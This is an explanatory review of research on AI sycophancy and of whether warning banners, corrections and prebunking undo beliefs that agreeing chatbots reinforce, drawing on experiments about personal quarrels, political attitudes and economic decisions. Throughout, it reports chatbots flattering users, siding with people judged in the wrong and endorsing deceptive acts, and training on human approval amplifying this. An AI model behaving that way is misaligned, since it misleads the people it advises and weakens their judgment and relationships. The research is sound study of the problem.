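# Why disclaimers fail to undo beliefs that AI agreement has reinforced

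## What is a disclaimer meant to do to a belief?

AI chatbots often agree with users more than the facts warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. Researchers and legislators have proposed on-screen notices, hoping that users who know about this tendency will take it into account. Psychologists have long tested similar notices against rumours, false news and mistaken reports, and much of their vocabulary also applies to chatbots.

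Suppose a woman organises a weekend trip for her friends and leaves out one old friend, who has been difficult to be around lately. The friend finds out from the photographs and is hurt. The woman describes this to a chatbot and asks whether she did anything wrong. The chatbot answers that her choice was reasonable and adds that the friend would probably not have enjoyed the trip anyway. Throughout the conversation, a banner about the chatbot appears above the chat: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."

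The quarrel is invented, but the banner's wording comes from an experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people who had been through a real dispute of one of four kinds, including "excluding someone". Each participant discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified. The design builds on a live-chat study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

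### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. An agreeing AI is a chatbot that behaves this way, whether by default or because an experimenter instructed it to.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed widely on which of 24 concrete behaviours were sycophantic. Ye and colleagues sort the behaviours by whether the AI endorses a user's position ("leaving her out was reasonable") or the user as a person ("you are a thoughtful friend"), and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. An AI can be sycophantic even when it disagrees with the user's literal words. If the woman had opened by confessing that she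 had behaved badly, a chatbot that assured her she had not would have flattered her while contradicting her. Cheng and colleagues call this wider pattern social sycophancy.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions hold together: the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth alone doesn't meet these conditions, so a chatbot can acknowledge how unpleasant the quarrel must have been without being sycophantic, but it probably is sycophantic if it says the woman was right without asking what the friend knew or expected.

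Training on human approval can produce the habit of agreeing. People compare candidate answers, a scoring model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters in one widely used dataset leaned towards answers that matched their own views. When raters do this, the scores favour those answers too, and training can amplify the bias. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), even light training towards high scores increases agreement when users hold a false belief and answers that agree with it score higher on average than answers that correct it.

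The lean towards agreement may be slight. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the lean was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They also found pressure towards agreement in the criteria that automated judges apply and in the personal user profiles given to chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor to the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025.

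### The AI, the belief and the action

A remedy could change the woman's opinion of the chatbot, so that she trusts it less or thinks it biased. It could change her belief about the quarrel, so that she is less sure she was in the right. It could also change what she intends to do, so that she rings the friend and apologises. She may trust the chatbot less but remain just as sure she was right, or become less sure and still not ring the friend.

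In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) distinguish general trust in AI from reliance on a particular AI claim. Someone who distrusts AI may still use its output when it fits what they already think. This is a problem for any remedy that works through distrust, because an agreeing AI supplies exactly that kind of output.

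Beliefs are also only loosely linked to actions. In *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, Lee and Albarracín (2025) define a belief as a judgment of how likely it is that something has a certain attribute or outcome, such as "leaving her out was probably fair". They say a belief shapes behaviour when the person considers it with an action in mind, when few steps of reasoning separate the two, and when the person remembers the connection. They cite an average correlation of 0.17 between belief and behaviour, so beliefs account for about 3% of the variation in what people do. The woman might come to doubt that she was right and still not ring her friend, because she has already told everyone that the friend overreacted. Or she might apologise to save the friendship while still believing she was right.

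Experiments therefore need separate questions about the AI and about the user's own beliefs or intentions. A perception measure is a rating of the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how far they trusted the chatbot, how objective and how good its replies seemed, how understood and cared for they felt, and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. An influence measure is a rating of what the user now believes or intends about the matter discussed. In the same study, participants rated their own behaviour on a seven-point scale from wrong to right, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened."

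The distinction between perception and influence matters for disclaimers because labels on agreeing chatbots have so far affected perception more than influence. Influence measures are also limited, since they record what people report just after the chat and don't track what they do later.

### Before, during and after the conversation

Remedies also differ in when they reach the user. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, isolated timing by showing people the same "true" and "false" tags immediately before, during or immediately after they read news headlines, and then asking them a week later how accurate the headlines were. For conversations with an AI, the main options look like this:

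| Remedy | Usual timing | What the woman might read |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | Before | Chatbots often accept the storyteller's version and leave the other person out. If the reply never considers why your friend was hurt, ask it to argue her side. |
| Disclaimer (label) | During | This chatbot is AI, not human. |
| Warning | During, sometimes before | This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong. |
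| Correction | After | It is false that your friend would not have enjoyed the trip. She had kept the weekend free and was looking forward to it. |
| Debriefing | After | The researchers instructed this chatbot to take your side. |

A disclaimer is a general notice about the AI, while a warning describes a specific risk. The banner above the woman's chat is strictly a warning, although in everyday speech people would call it a disclaimer too. A warning given in advance is called a forewarning.

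Prebunking, also known as inoculation, combines a warning that someone may try to mislead you with a refutation supplied ahead of time (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*). The refutation can address one false claim or a technique that recurs across many claims. With an agreeing AI, it can usually address only the technique, because nobody knows beforehand what a user will ask. A prebunking exercise may give people the counterarguments or have them produce their own, often in a game or quiz.

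Researchers use these names inconsistently. Brashier and colleagues call a "false" tag prebunking if it comes before the headline, although the tag contains no explanation. *Enhancing misinformation correction* also counts up-front warnings as prebunking, alongside inoculation and training in media literacy. Two studies of "prebunking" may have tested quite different things, so the wording participants saw is a better guide to what a study tested than the label in its title.

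A correction comes after a claim and states that the claim is false, with or without reasons. It is also called debunking, usually when it explains the error or supplies accurate information. Debriefing, in which experimenters tell participants afterwards what was false or staged, is easy to confuse with correction. Ibrahim and colleagues told their participants at the end that the chatbot's stance was part of the experiment and not an actual judgment of them. Such a statement means the chatbot's verdict is not evidence, but it doesn't tell participants who was right in the quarrel.

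### Discrediting the source or answering the claim

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) summarises research on warning design as a sequence: people must notice a warning, understand it and treat it as relevant to their decision before they can respond to it. A banner above every conversation may fail at the first step, because users stop noticing it. It may even raise their trust, if they take the admission that the AI can be wrong as a sign of honesty.

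Suppose the woman does notice, understand and accept the warning. She now has reason to trust the chatbot less, but no reason to conclude that it was wrong about her, since a chatbot that agrees with everybody will also agree with people who are in the right. The most she can reasonably do is disregard its answer and return to whatever she thought before she asked. It seems fair to judge a disclaimer by whether it gets her back to that earlier view, not by whether it persuades her that she behaved badly.

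A correction addresses the claim rather than its source. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, used invented news reports to separate correcting a claim from discrediting its source. In one report, a researcher recommends a blood-pressure drug for the symptoms of menopause. To discredit the source, a gynaecologist reveals that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's manufacturer. To correct the claim, the gynaecologist says the evidence shows that the drug does not work for this purpose. Ecker and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, because every correction also implies that the source was unreliable at least once. But readers who learn only about the funding still don't know whether the drug works.

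It also matters whether another explanation replaces the discredited belief. Lee and Albarracín draw on the theory of mental models, which holds that people understand events by building a coherent causal account of them. People are often unwilling to give up a false part of that account if nothing replaces it, and prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. By the end of the chat, the woman believes that she had good reasons, that her friend would not have enjoyed herself, and that the hurt was an overreaction. The banner casts doubt on the AI but offers no other explanation of why the friend was upset. A correction can explain that the friend had kept the weekend free and so had reason to feel shut out.

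Unlike a disclaimer, a correction requires someone to know the truth. A company can put one banner over millions of conversations without reading any of them. To correct the chatbot about this quarrel, someone would need to know what the friend had planned for the weekend, and there may be no agreed answer about who was in the right. So corrections, which fit the claim most closely, are also the hardest remedy to supply in the personal conversations that worry researchers most.

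### How an experiment shows that a remedy worked

If the woman grows less sure of herself after reading a banner, something else may be the cause. Researchers therefore need a control group that goes through the same procedure without the banner. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three banner groups, all of which talked to the same agreeing AI. One banner group saw a plain notice that the chatbot is AI, one saw the warning from the running example, and one saw that warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Because assignment was random, a difference between groups that is too large to be chance is probably due to the banner.

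What an experiment measures depends on its control group. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing AI with one that did not take the user's side, which measures how much influence the agreement adds. To measure how much influence a banner removes, an experiment would compare the agreeing AI with and without one. Finding what share of the added influence the banner removes would require all three groups: the agreeing AI with a banner, the same AI without one, and the AI that does not take the user's side.

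Preregistration means filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which guards against picking out lucky results. Three banners and eight outcomes make 24 comparisons. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, about one comparison would appear to show an effect even if the banners had none.

An effect size states how large a difference is. The most common one, written *d*, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread (standard deviation) of the individual scores:

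*d* = (average with the remedy − average without it) ÷ spread of scores

Suppose that ratings of "I was in the right" have a spread of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, and that a banner lowers the average by 0.3 points. Then *d* is −0.2, with the minus sign showing that the ratings fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Someone picked at random from the group without the banner would feel more in the right than someone picked at random from the banner group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect. Some studies report *g*, which is *d* adjusted for small samples.

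A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in each such estimate as a range. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval the same way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. Ibrahim and colleagues also set a smallest effect of interest in advance, at *d* = 0.15. Under their rule, an interval for improvement from −0.05 to 0.10 would support the conclusion that a banner has no worthwhile benefit, while one from 0.05 to 0.25 would show that it helps. An interval from −0.05 to 0.25 would support neither conclusion. "No significant effect" can mean either that a remedy does not work or that the study was too imprecise to tell, and the interval helps distinguish the two.

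### Changing the model or changing the screen

All the remedies in the table leave the chatbot's reply unchanged. Developers could instead use model-side mitigation, which changes the reply itself through training or instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest replies that include several perspectives, or a chatbot that asks questions to help users think before it validates anything. Interface-side mitigation leaves the model alone and changes what surrounds the reply, for example with banners, reminders or added views.

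Under a banner, the woman still reads that she was right, and she has to discount it herself at a moment when she would rather not. If developers change the model instead, the chatbot might ask what the friend had been told about the trip, and it might never tell her she was right.

Even so, banners are cheap and need no retraining, and a legislature can require one in a sentence. This may partly explain why legislative proposals on companion chatbots have included warning labels. Van der Linden and colleagues similarly argue that measures against misinformation aimed at individuals depend less on technology companies' ability and willingness to act than measures aimed at the system, and raise fewer worries about free expression.

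A remedy is interface-side if it leaves the original reply in place, whoever or whatever writes the addition. A panel beside the chat that describes how the friend probably saw the weekend is an interface-side remedy even if a second AI writes it, because the sentence that told the woman she was right is still on the screen.

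## How much does an agreeing AI strengthen a belief?

People who discussed a real quarrel with an agreeing AI in a single chat felt more in the right than people whose AI criticised them, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference looks much smaller when the comparison is with a neutral AI. In a large experiment on other kinds of decisions, ordinary AI advice even moved people away from their first leanings. So the size of the effect a disclaimer would have to undo depends heavily on the comparison researchers choose.

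### How often chatbots take the user's side

The one-point figure comes from Cheng and colleagues, who published the full version of their study in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with human judgments on 11,587 requests. They calculated the share of approving replies among those that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do.

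On ordinary requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases, and the models approved 48 percentage points more often on average. A harder test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also approved 47% of the time when users described harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

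Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The number appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since a percentage increase over the Reddit readers' rate of zero is undefined. It also covers only replies that took an explicit stance, which for the typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice. Chatbots often avoid giving a verdict on someone's plans, but when they do give one, it usually favours the user.

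### Quarrels discussed with an AI that agrees or disapproves

In the live chat, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues chose types of conflict that were ambiguous, so that people's views could change, and fairly minor, to avoid causing distress. They instructed one version of the AI to endorse the user's behaviour, about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and the other to disapprove of it. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from Reddit, on the side that readers had judged wrong, and read a single AI reply. The table shows the difference that the agreeing version made to average ratings, all on seven-point scales.

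| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

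In the live chat, people rated how right they had been at about 4.2 on average after talking to the disapproving AI and 5.2 after the agreeing one. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points, so *d* is about 0.6. The same calculation gives about −0.25 for willingness to repair the relationship. The chat therefore changed people's judgments of their own behavior more than their intentions, which is expected if beliefs are only loosely tied to actions. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, probably because people had no memories of their own to weigh against the AI's reply.

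The change appeared in participants' letters to the other person in the conflict as well as in their ratings. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of letters from people who had received disapproving replies, and in 50% from people who had received agreeing ones. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

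One of the experiments included something close to a disclaimer. An AI wrote all of the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but the researchers found no sign that agreement influenced them less. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction. A warm, human-like tone did not detectably change people's judgments of the quarrel either, so making a chatbot sound colder seems unlikely to help.

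The main difficulty with these experiments is that they compare an agreeing AI with a disapproving one. The two probably push people in opposite directions, so the one-point gap combines both effects. Someone who had consulted no AI might have given herself a 4.2, a 5.2 or something in between. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

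### Three weeks with an agreeing or a neutral AI

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral AI for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. GPT-4o leans towards agreement even without instructions, so they added a second step that removed validating language from its replies. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to an agreeing AI, this neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers picked topics in which the user was considering or had already done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval could do the most harm there.

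After each conversation, participants rated how certain they felt in their perspective. People with the agreeing AI were more certain than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, and their intellectual humility at the end was almost identical to that of the neutral group (*d* = 0.01). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues focused on conflicts. After a single conversation, people with the agreeing AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people with the neutral AI.

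Some of the one-point gap in the live chat therefore probably came from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves, but it's unclear how much. If people take neutral replies as approval, then both groups in the three-week study had an AI that seemed to be on their side, and both may have become surer than they would have been alone. Comparing them with the group without an AI can't resolve this, because that group only answered surveys at the beginning and the end. Feeling certain of one's perspective also differs from feeling that one behaved well.

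The agreeing AI left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral one did. By the end of the three weeks, they rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask someone close to them.

In another of the experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or neutral AI and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who talked to the agreeing AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). This feeling could protect a belief without directly strengthening it. If the woman who left her friend out of the weekend trip feels she has discussed it enough, she may never mention it to someone who would have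 told her it was unkind.

### Political views, facts and flattery

Another way to measure what an agreeing AI adds is to compare it with a conversation about something unrelated. Rathje and colleagues did this for political attitudes in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), which covers three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted with it about owning cats and dogs.

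The second experiment extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, using GPT-5. Across the experiments, agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing chatbots made them less so. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that agreement raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while disagreement lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control chat. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

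These shifts are small, but they followed one brief conversation on subjects most people have already heard argued many times. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and the ones that disagreed highly biased.

In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of a chatbot telling people they are right from the effect of it giving them reasons. Some chatbots supported or challenged the user with facts, and others did so without any. When the chatbots supplied facts, the agreeing one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one. When they supplied none, the researchers found no difference between the two. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on extremity and certainty, and validation accounted for how much people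 enjoyed the chat.

Facts can be one-sided even when they are all true, so there may be no error to correct. A banner that warns of flattery may also draw attention away from the selection of evidence and toward the compliments, which people enjoy but which seem to have little effect on their political views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a related effect in a task where people try to discover a hidden rule, so the problem may extend beyond politics.

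### Decisions that moved the other way

The strongest evidence against the common worry about agreeing AI comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which tested 1,510 people on 30 decisions that economists often study. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund, or what tax somebody owed. Each person read ten of the tasks and, for each one, said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for about three minutes or went straight to the final decision.

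Because everyone stated a leaning first, Conlon and Schwardmann could measure whether the AI drove people further apart:

gap = (average choice of those first leaning up) − (average choice of those first leaning down)

Chatting with an AI on ordinary instructions narrowed the gap between people who had leaned up and people who had leaned down, whereas simply reinforcing what they already thought should have widened it. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat, people who had leaned up chose 0.113 lower and people who had leaned down chose 0.103 higher, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth. It shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The only task with a marginally significant widening asked people what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

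The AI favoured the user's side, so impartiality does not explain this. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if that consideration supported the user's leaning. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported that leaning, but 38% did not. In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards signing up for more paid counting jobs. The AI agreed that this could increase earnings, then warned that repetitive counting often takes longer than people expect. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked reasons for going the other way, so one unfamiliar objection may influence them more than several familiar arguments in favour.

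Conlon and Schwardmann also instructed a version of the AI to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of supportive considerations rose to 77%, and most of the benefit disappeared. The gap shrank by only 0.033, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. So sycophancy pushed people towards their first leanings, but even this version did not leave them further apart than people who had no chat.

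Other explanations fit the data less well. More flattery moved people closer to their leanings, when it should have moved them further away if they were recoiling from obvious flattery. The effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer, which counts against the explanation that they merely benefited from extra time to think. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary AI, which suggests that they learned something. The share of supportive arguments also predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did, much as Rathje and colleagues found for political views.

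Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Contrary to the result, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic AI would make choices diverge.

In the experiment, people who talked to the ordinary AI became more certain that their final choice was the best one for them, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. That seems reasonable, since their answers had improved. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further, while apparently doing less to reduce errors. An agreeing AI can therefore make people surer of a choice without changing it, an effect that an experiment recording only decisions would miss.

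### Why the results differ

Results differ partly because researchers used the word "sycophantic" for quite different chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models and found that their ordinary AI was fairly typical, while their more sycophantic version gave more one-sided support than any of the 54. Rathje and colleagues found an effect when they instructed the chatbot to validate people, but no significant effect with unmodified GPT-4o. On this evidence, ordinary chatbots threaten people's judgment less than the instructed ones that produce the most striking results.

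But Cheng and colleagues found that their agreeing AI endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do. The two claims are compatible because Cheng and colleagues counted verdicts on the user's conduct, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments. A chatbot can tell someone that her decision was reasonable and still mention a good reason against it.

Users may not notice that difference. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with an affirming, a challenging or a default chatbot. People enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the affirming one and put similar effort into thinking about their problem, but that doesn't mean the two had the same effect on their beliefs.

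The kind of question probably matters more. In most of the 30 tasks, participants had only just formed a leaning on an unfamiliar problem and had little reason to defend it. Many of the tasks also paid participants more for better decisions, and the AI could provide useful knowledge, such as how to work out a tax bill. In a quarrel, people have often been rehearsing their side for days, and their opinion of themselves is at stake. The AI also has only the user's account of the quarrel.

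Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and other tasks, which counts against a simple division between practical and moral questions. But deciding how much money to share with a stranger differs from deciding whether one has treated a friend badly. They accept that agreement may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved, and cite the studies of politics and personal conflict as possible examples.

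The same division may explain why researchers disagree about what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI on a personal situation, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People seem to want information when they are deciding how to invest, but often want to feel understood when they describe a quarrel.

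For advice on practical decisions, then, a warning that leads people to ignore an ordinary chatbot could do harm, because they would lose its objections along with its flattery. For judgments of one's own conduct, the live chat gives a rough upper limit on a banner's benefit. Even a banner that completely cancelled the agreeing AI's influence would probably lower people's sense of being right by no more than one point, and perhaps by much less. If the AI's own contribution were a *d* of 0.2, a banner that removed half of it would lower ratings by 0.1, which is less than the 0.15 set as the smallest effect of interest in the warning experiment. A banner could then look useless partly because the AI's influence was small to begin with.

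### Severe cases in ordinary use

Averages from experiments can hide rare cases in which a chatbot influences someone far more. To find such cases, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that risked distorting users' picture of reality, leading them to value judgments that were not really their own, or getting them to act against their values. In the worst of these, according to Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, the AI shapes a person's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it fundamentally compromises their judgment.

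The researchers found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports rates of about 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs about reality and about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which the quarrel experiments also dealt with. Even a very low rate affects many people when hundreds of millions use chatbots.

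These figures describe what happened in the conversations. The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure users' beliefs before and after. Some users may already have held the same beliefs and gone looking for support. The study also covers much more than agreement, since a chatbot can take over someone's decisions without flattering them. But it suggests that the people most affected won't necessarily complain. The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru* notes that users at first rated these conversations positively.

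## Why do people go on using information they know was withdrawn?

A disclaimer is meant to make people discount advice that they are reading or have just read. Psychologists studied how well people do this long before chatbots existed, usually by telling them something, retracting it and checking whether they still used it. Many people keep using the information even when they remember the retraction, which researchers call the continued influence effect.

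### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiment uses an invented news report about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used the story in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert used it again in 1994, when they named the effect. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the experiment online with 78 people, who read the report as 15 short messages and could not return to earlier ones. The sixth message implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had contributed to the fire. For some readers, the thirteenth message retracted this, and some of those readers then learned from the fourteenth that the real cause was arson.

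Afterwards, everyone answered two kinds of question. Factual questions, such as "What business was the firm in?", check that people followed the story. Inference questions, such as "What might have caused the fumes?", don't mention paint or gas, but people can bring them up in their answers. Someone who blames exploding gas cylinders is still using the withdrawn cause, and the researchers count how often this happens. They also ask whether people noticed the correction, to separate those who missed it from those who remember it and still use the withdrawn cause.

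A complete experiment needs at least three groups: people who never read the false cause, people who read it, and people who read it and then a correction. Researchers can compare the second and third groups to measure how much of the false cause's influence the correction removed, and the first and third to measure how much remained. Connor Desai and Reimers found that a correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, but they had no group that never read about them.

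Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, measured how much a correction reduces reliance on a false cause and how much reliance remains. In one of their experiments, 604 people each read four news stories, one for each combination of including or omitting a false cause and including or omitting a correction. One story was about flight delays that black ice had supposedly caused. Among people who answered questions immediately, on scales from 0 to 10, the correction reduced reliance on the false cause by a *d* of 0.89. But they still relied on it more than they did in stories that contained only the correction, by a *d* of 0.37. Both figures are scaled by the spread of the differences within each person, so it would be misleading to subtract one from the other or compare them with differences between separate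 groups.

How much influence seems to remain also depends on the baseline. A correction on its own made people rate the denied cause as less likely than if the story had never mentioned it (*d* = 0.48). The remaining influence would therefore look smaller, and might disappear, when compared with stories that never mentioned the false cause. This is less of a problem with open questions, where people have to bring up the false cause themselves. In a separate experiment using open questions with 276 people, Prike and colleagues again found continued influence, and the two baselines did not differ detectably.

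A week later, the correction had a much smaller effect on people who had read the false cause (0.39), and people relied on false causes more overall. They had also forgotten many of the stories' other details, scoring 5.5 out of 12, compared with 9.6 for those who answered immediately.

### Warnings about the effect itself

If people go on using withdrawn information without meaning to, it might help to tell them about the tendency. In 2010, psychologists at the University of Western Australia tried this with 125 students and a story about a minibus crash. An early message said the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home, and a later one said they were not elderly.

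Some students read either a general or a specific warning before the story. The general warning said that the media sometimes publish claims without checking them. The specific warning explained that people continue to rely on retracted information, gave two examples, and asked students not to rely on it in their answers. Another group read no warning but learned from the retraction that the passengers were actually college hockey players coming home from a victory party. The students then answered questions such as why the uninjured passengers had needed help getting up the embankment. A second experiment, with 92 students, combined the specific warning with the explanation about the hockey players.

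| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers (maximum 20) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction | 4.04 |
| General warning, then retraction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning, then retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction naming the hockey players | 2.22 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Specific warning, no retraction | 4.64 |
| Specific warning, then retraction naming the hockey players | 1.04 |
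| Specific warning, hockey players from the start | 0 |

The bare retraction reduced references to elderly passengers by about a fifth, too little to distinguish from chance with 25 students in a group. The specific warning reduced them by more than half, and so did telling students that the passengers were hockey players. Combining the two reduced them further, but 17 of the 42 students who received both still mentioned elderly passengers at least once. Warned students wrote just as much and remembered as many facts as the others, so the warning did not work by making them say less.

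The general warning is the closest of these to a chatbot disclaimer, and it had a detectable effect only among students who could recall the retraction. Unlike a notice that a chatbot may agree too much, the specific warning describes a habit of the reader's own mind.

In the second experiment, students who received the specific warning but no retraction mentioned elderly passengers 4.64 times on average, close to the 5.06 of the unwarned students in the first experiment. They made no mistake, since nobody had told them that the passengers were not elderly. But the similar counts suggest that the warning helped people act on a retraction when one came, and did not make them doubt the story in general. A user who reads a banner above a chat usually gets a warning with no later retraction.

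### How large the effect is across studies

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) averaged the results of 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation. The remaining influence was small, with a correlation of 0.05 (a *d* of about 0.1), so a typical correction in these experiments removed most of the effect.

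Walter and Tukachinsky report that corrections worked less well when people had encountered the false claim several times, when it came from a credible source, or when the correction arrived late. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, and came from the source that had made the false claim.

In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) measured how much corrections reduce belief in misinformation. Across 65 results, the average correlation was 0.35 (a *d* of about 0.75). It was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for real-world misinformation (a *d* of a little under 0.3). Most people can probably give up a belief about something invented for a study without much difficulty. Rebuttals were also more effective than forewarnings (0.38 against 0.16), and van der Linden and colleagues likewise conclude that corrections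 work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong.

A widely cited 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín found that corrections of scientific misinformation had an average effect of *d* = 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this average mixes two quantities. Chan and Albarracín counted the influence that corrections removed as positive and the influence that remained as negative, and then averaged them. If a correction removes 0.4 and leaves 0.4, the result is zero, even though the correction removed half of the misinformation's influence.

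Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the measure in their reply to this critique. They wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a misconception or merely reduce it, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. They add that they never claimed corrections have no effect, and they estimate the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). The two sides disagree more about what counts as success than about what happens to people's beliefs.

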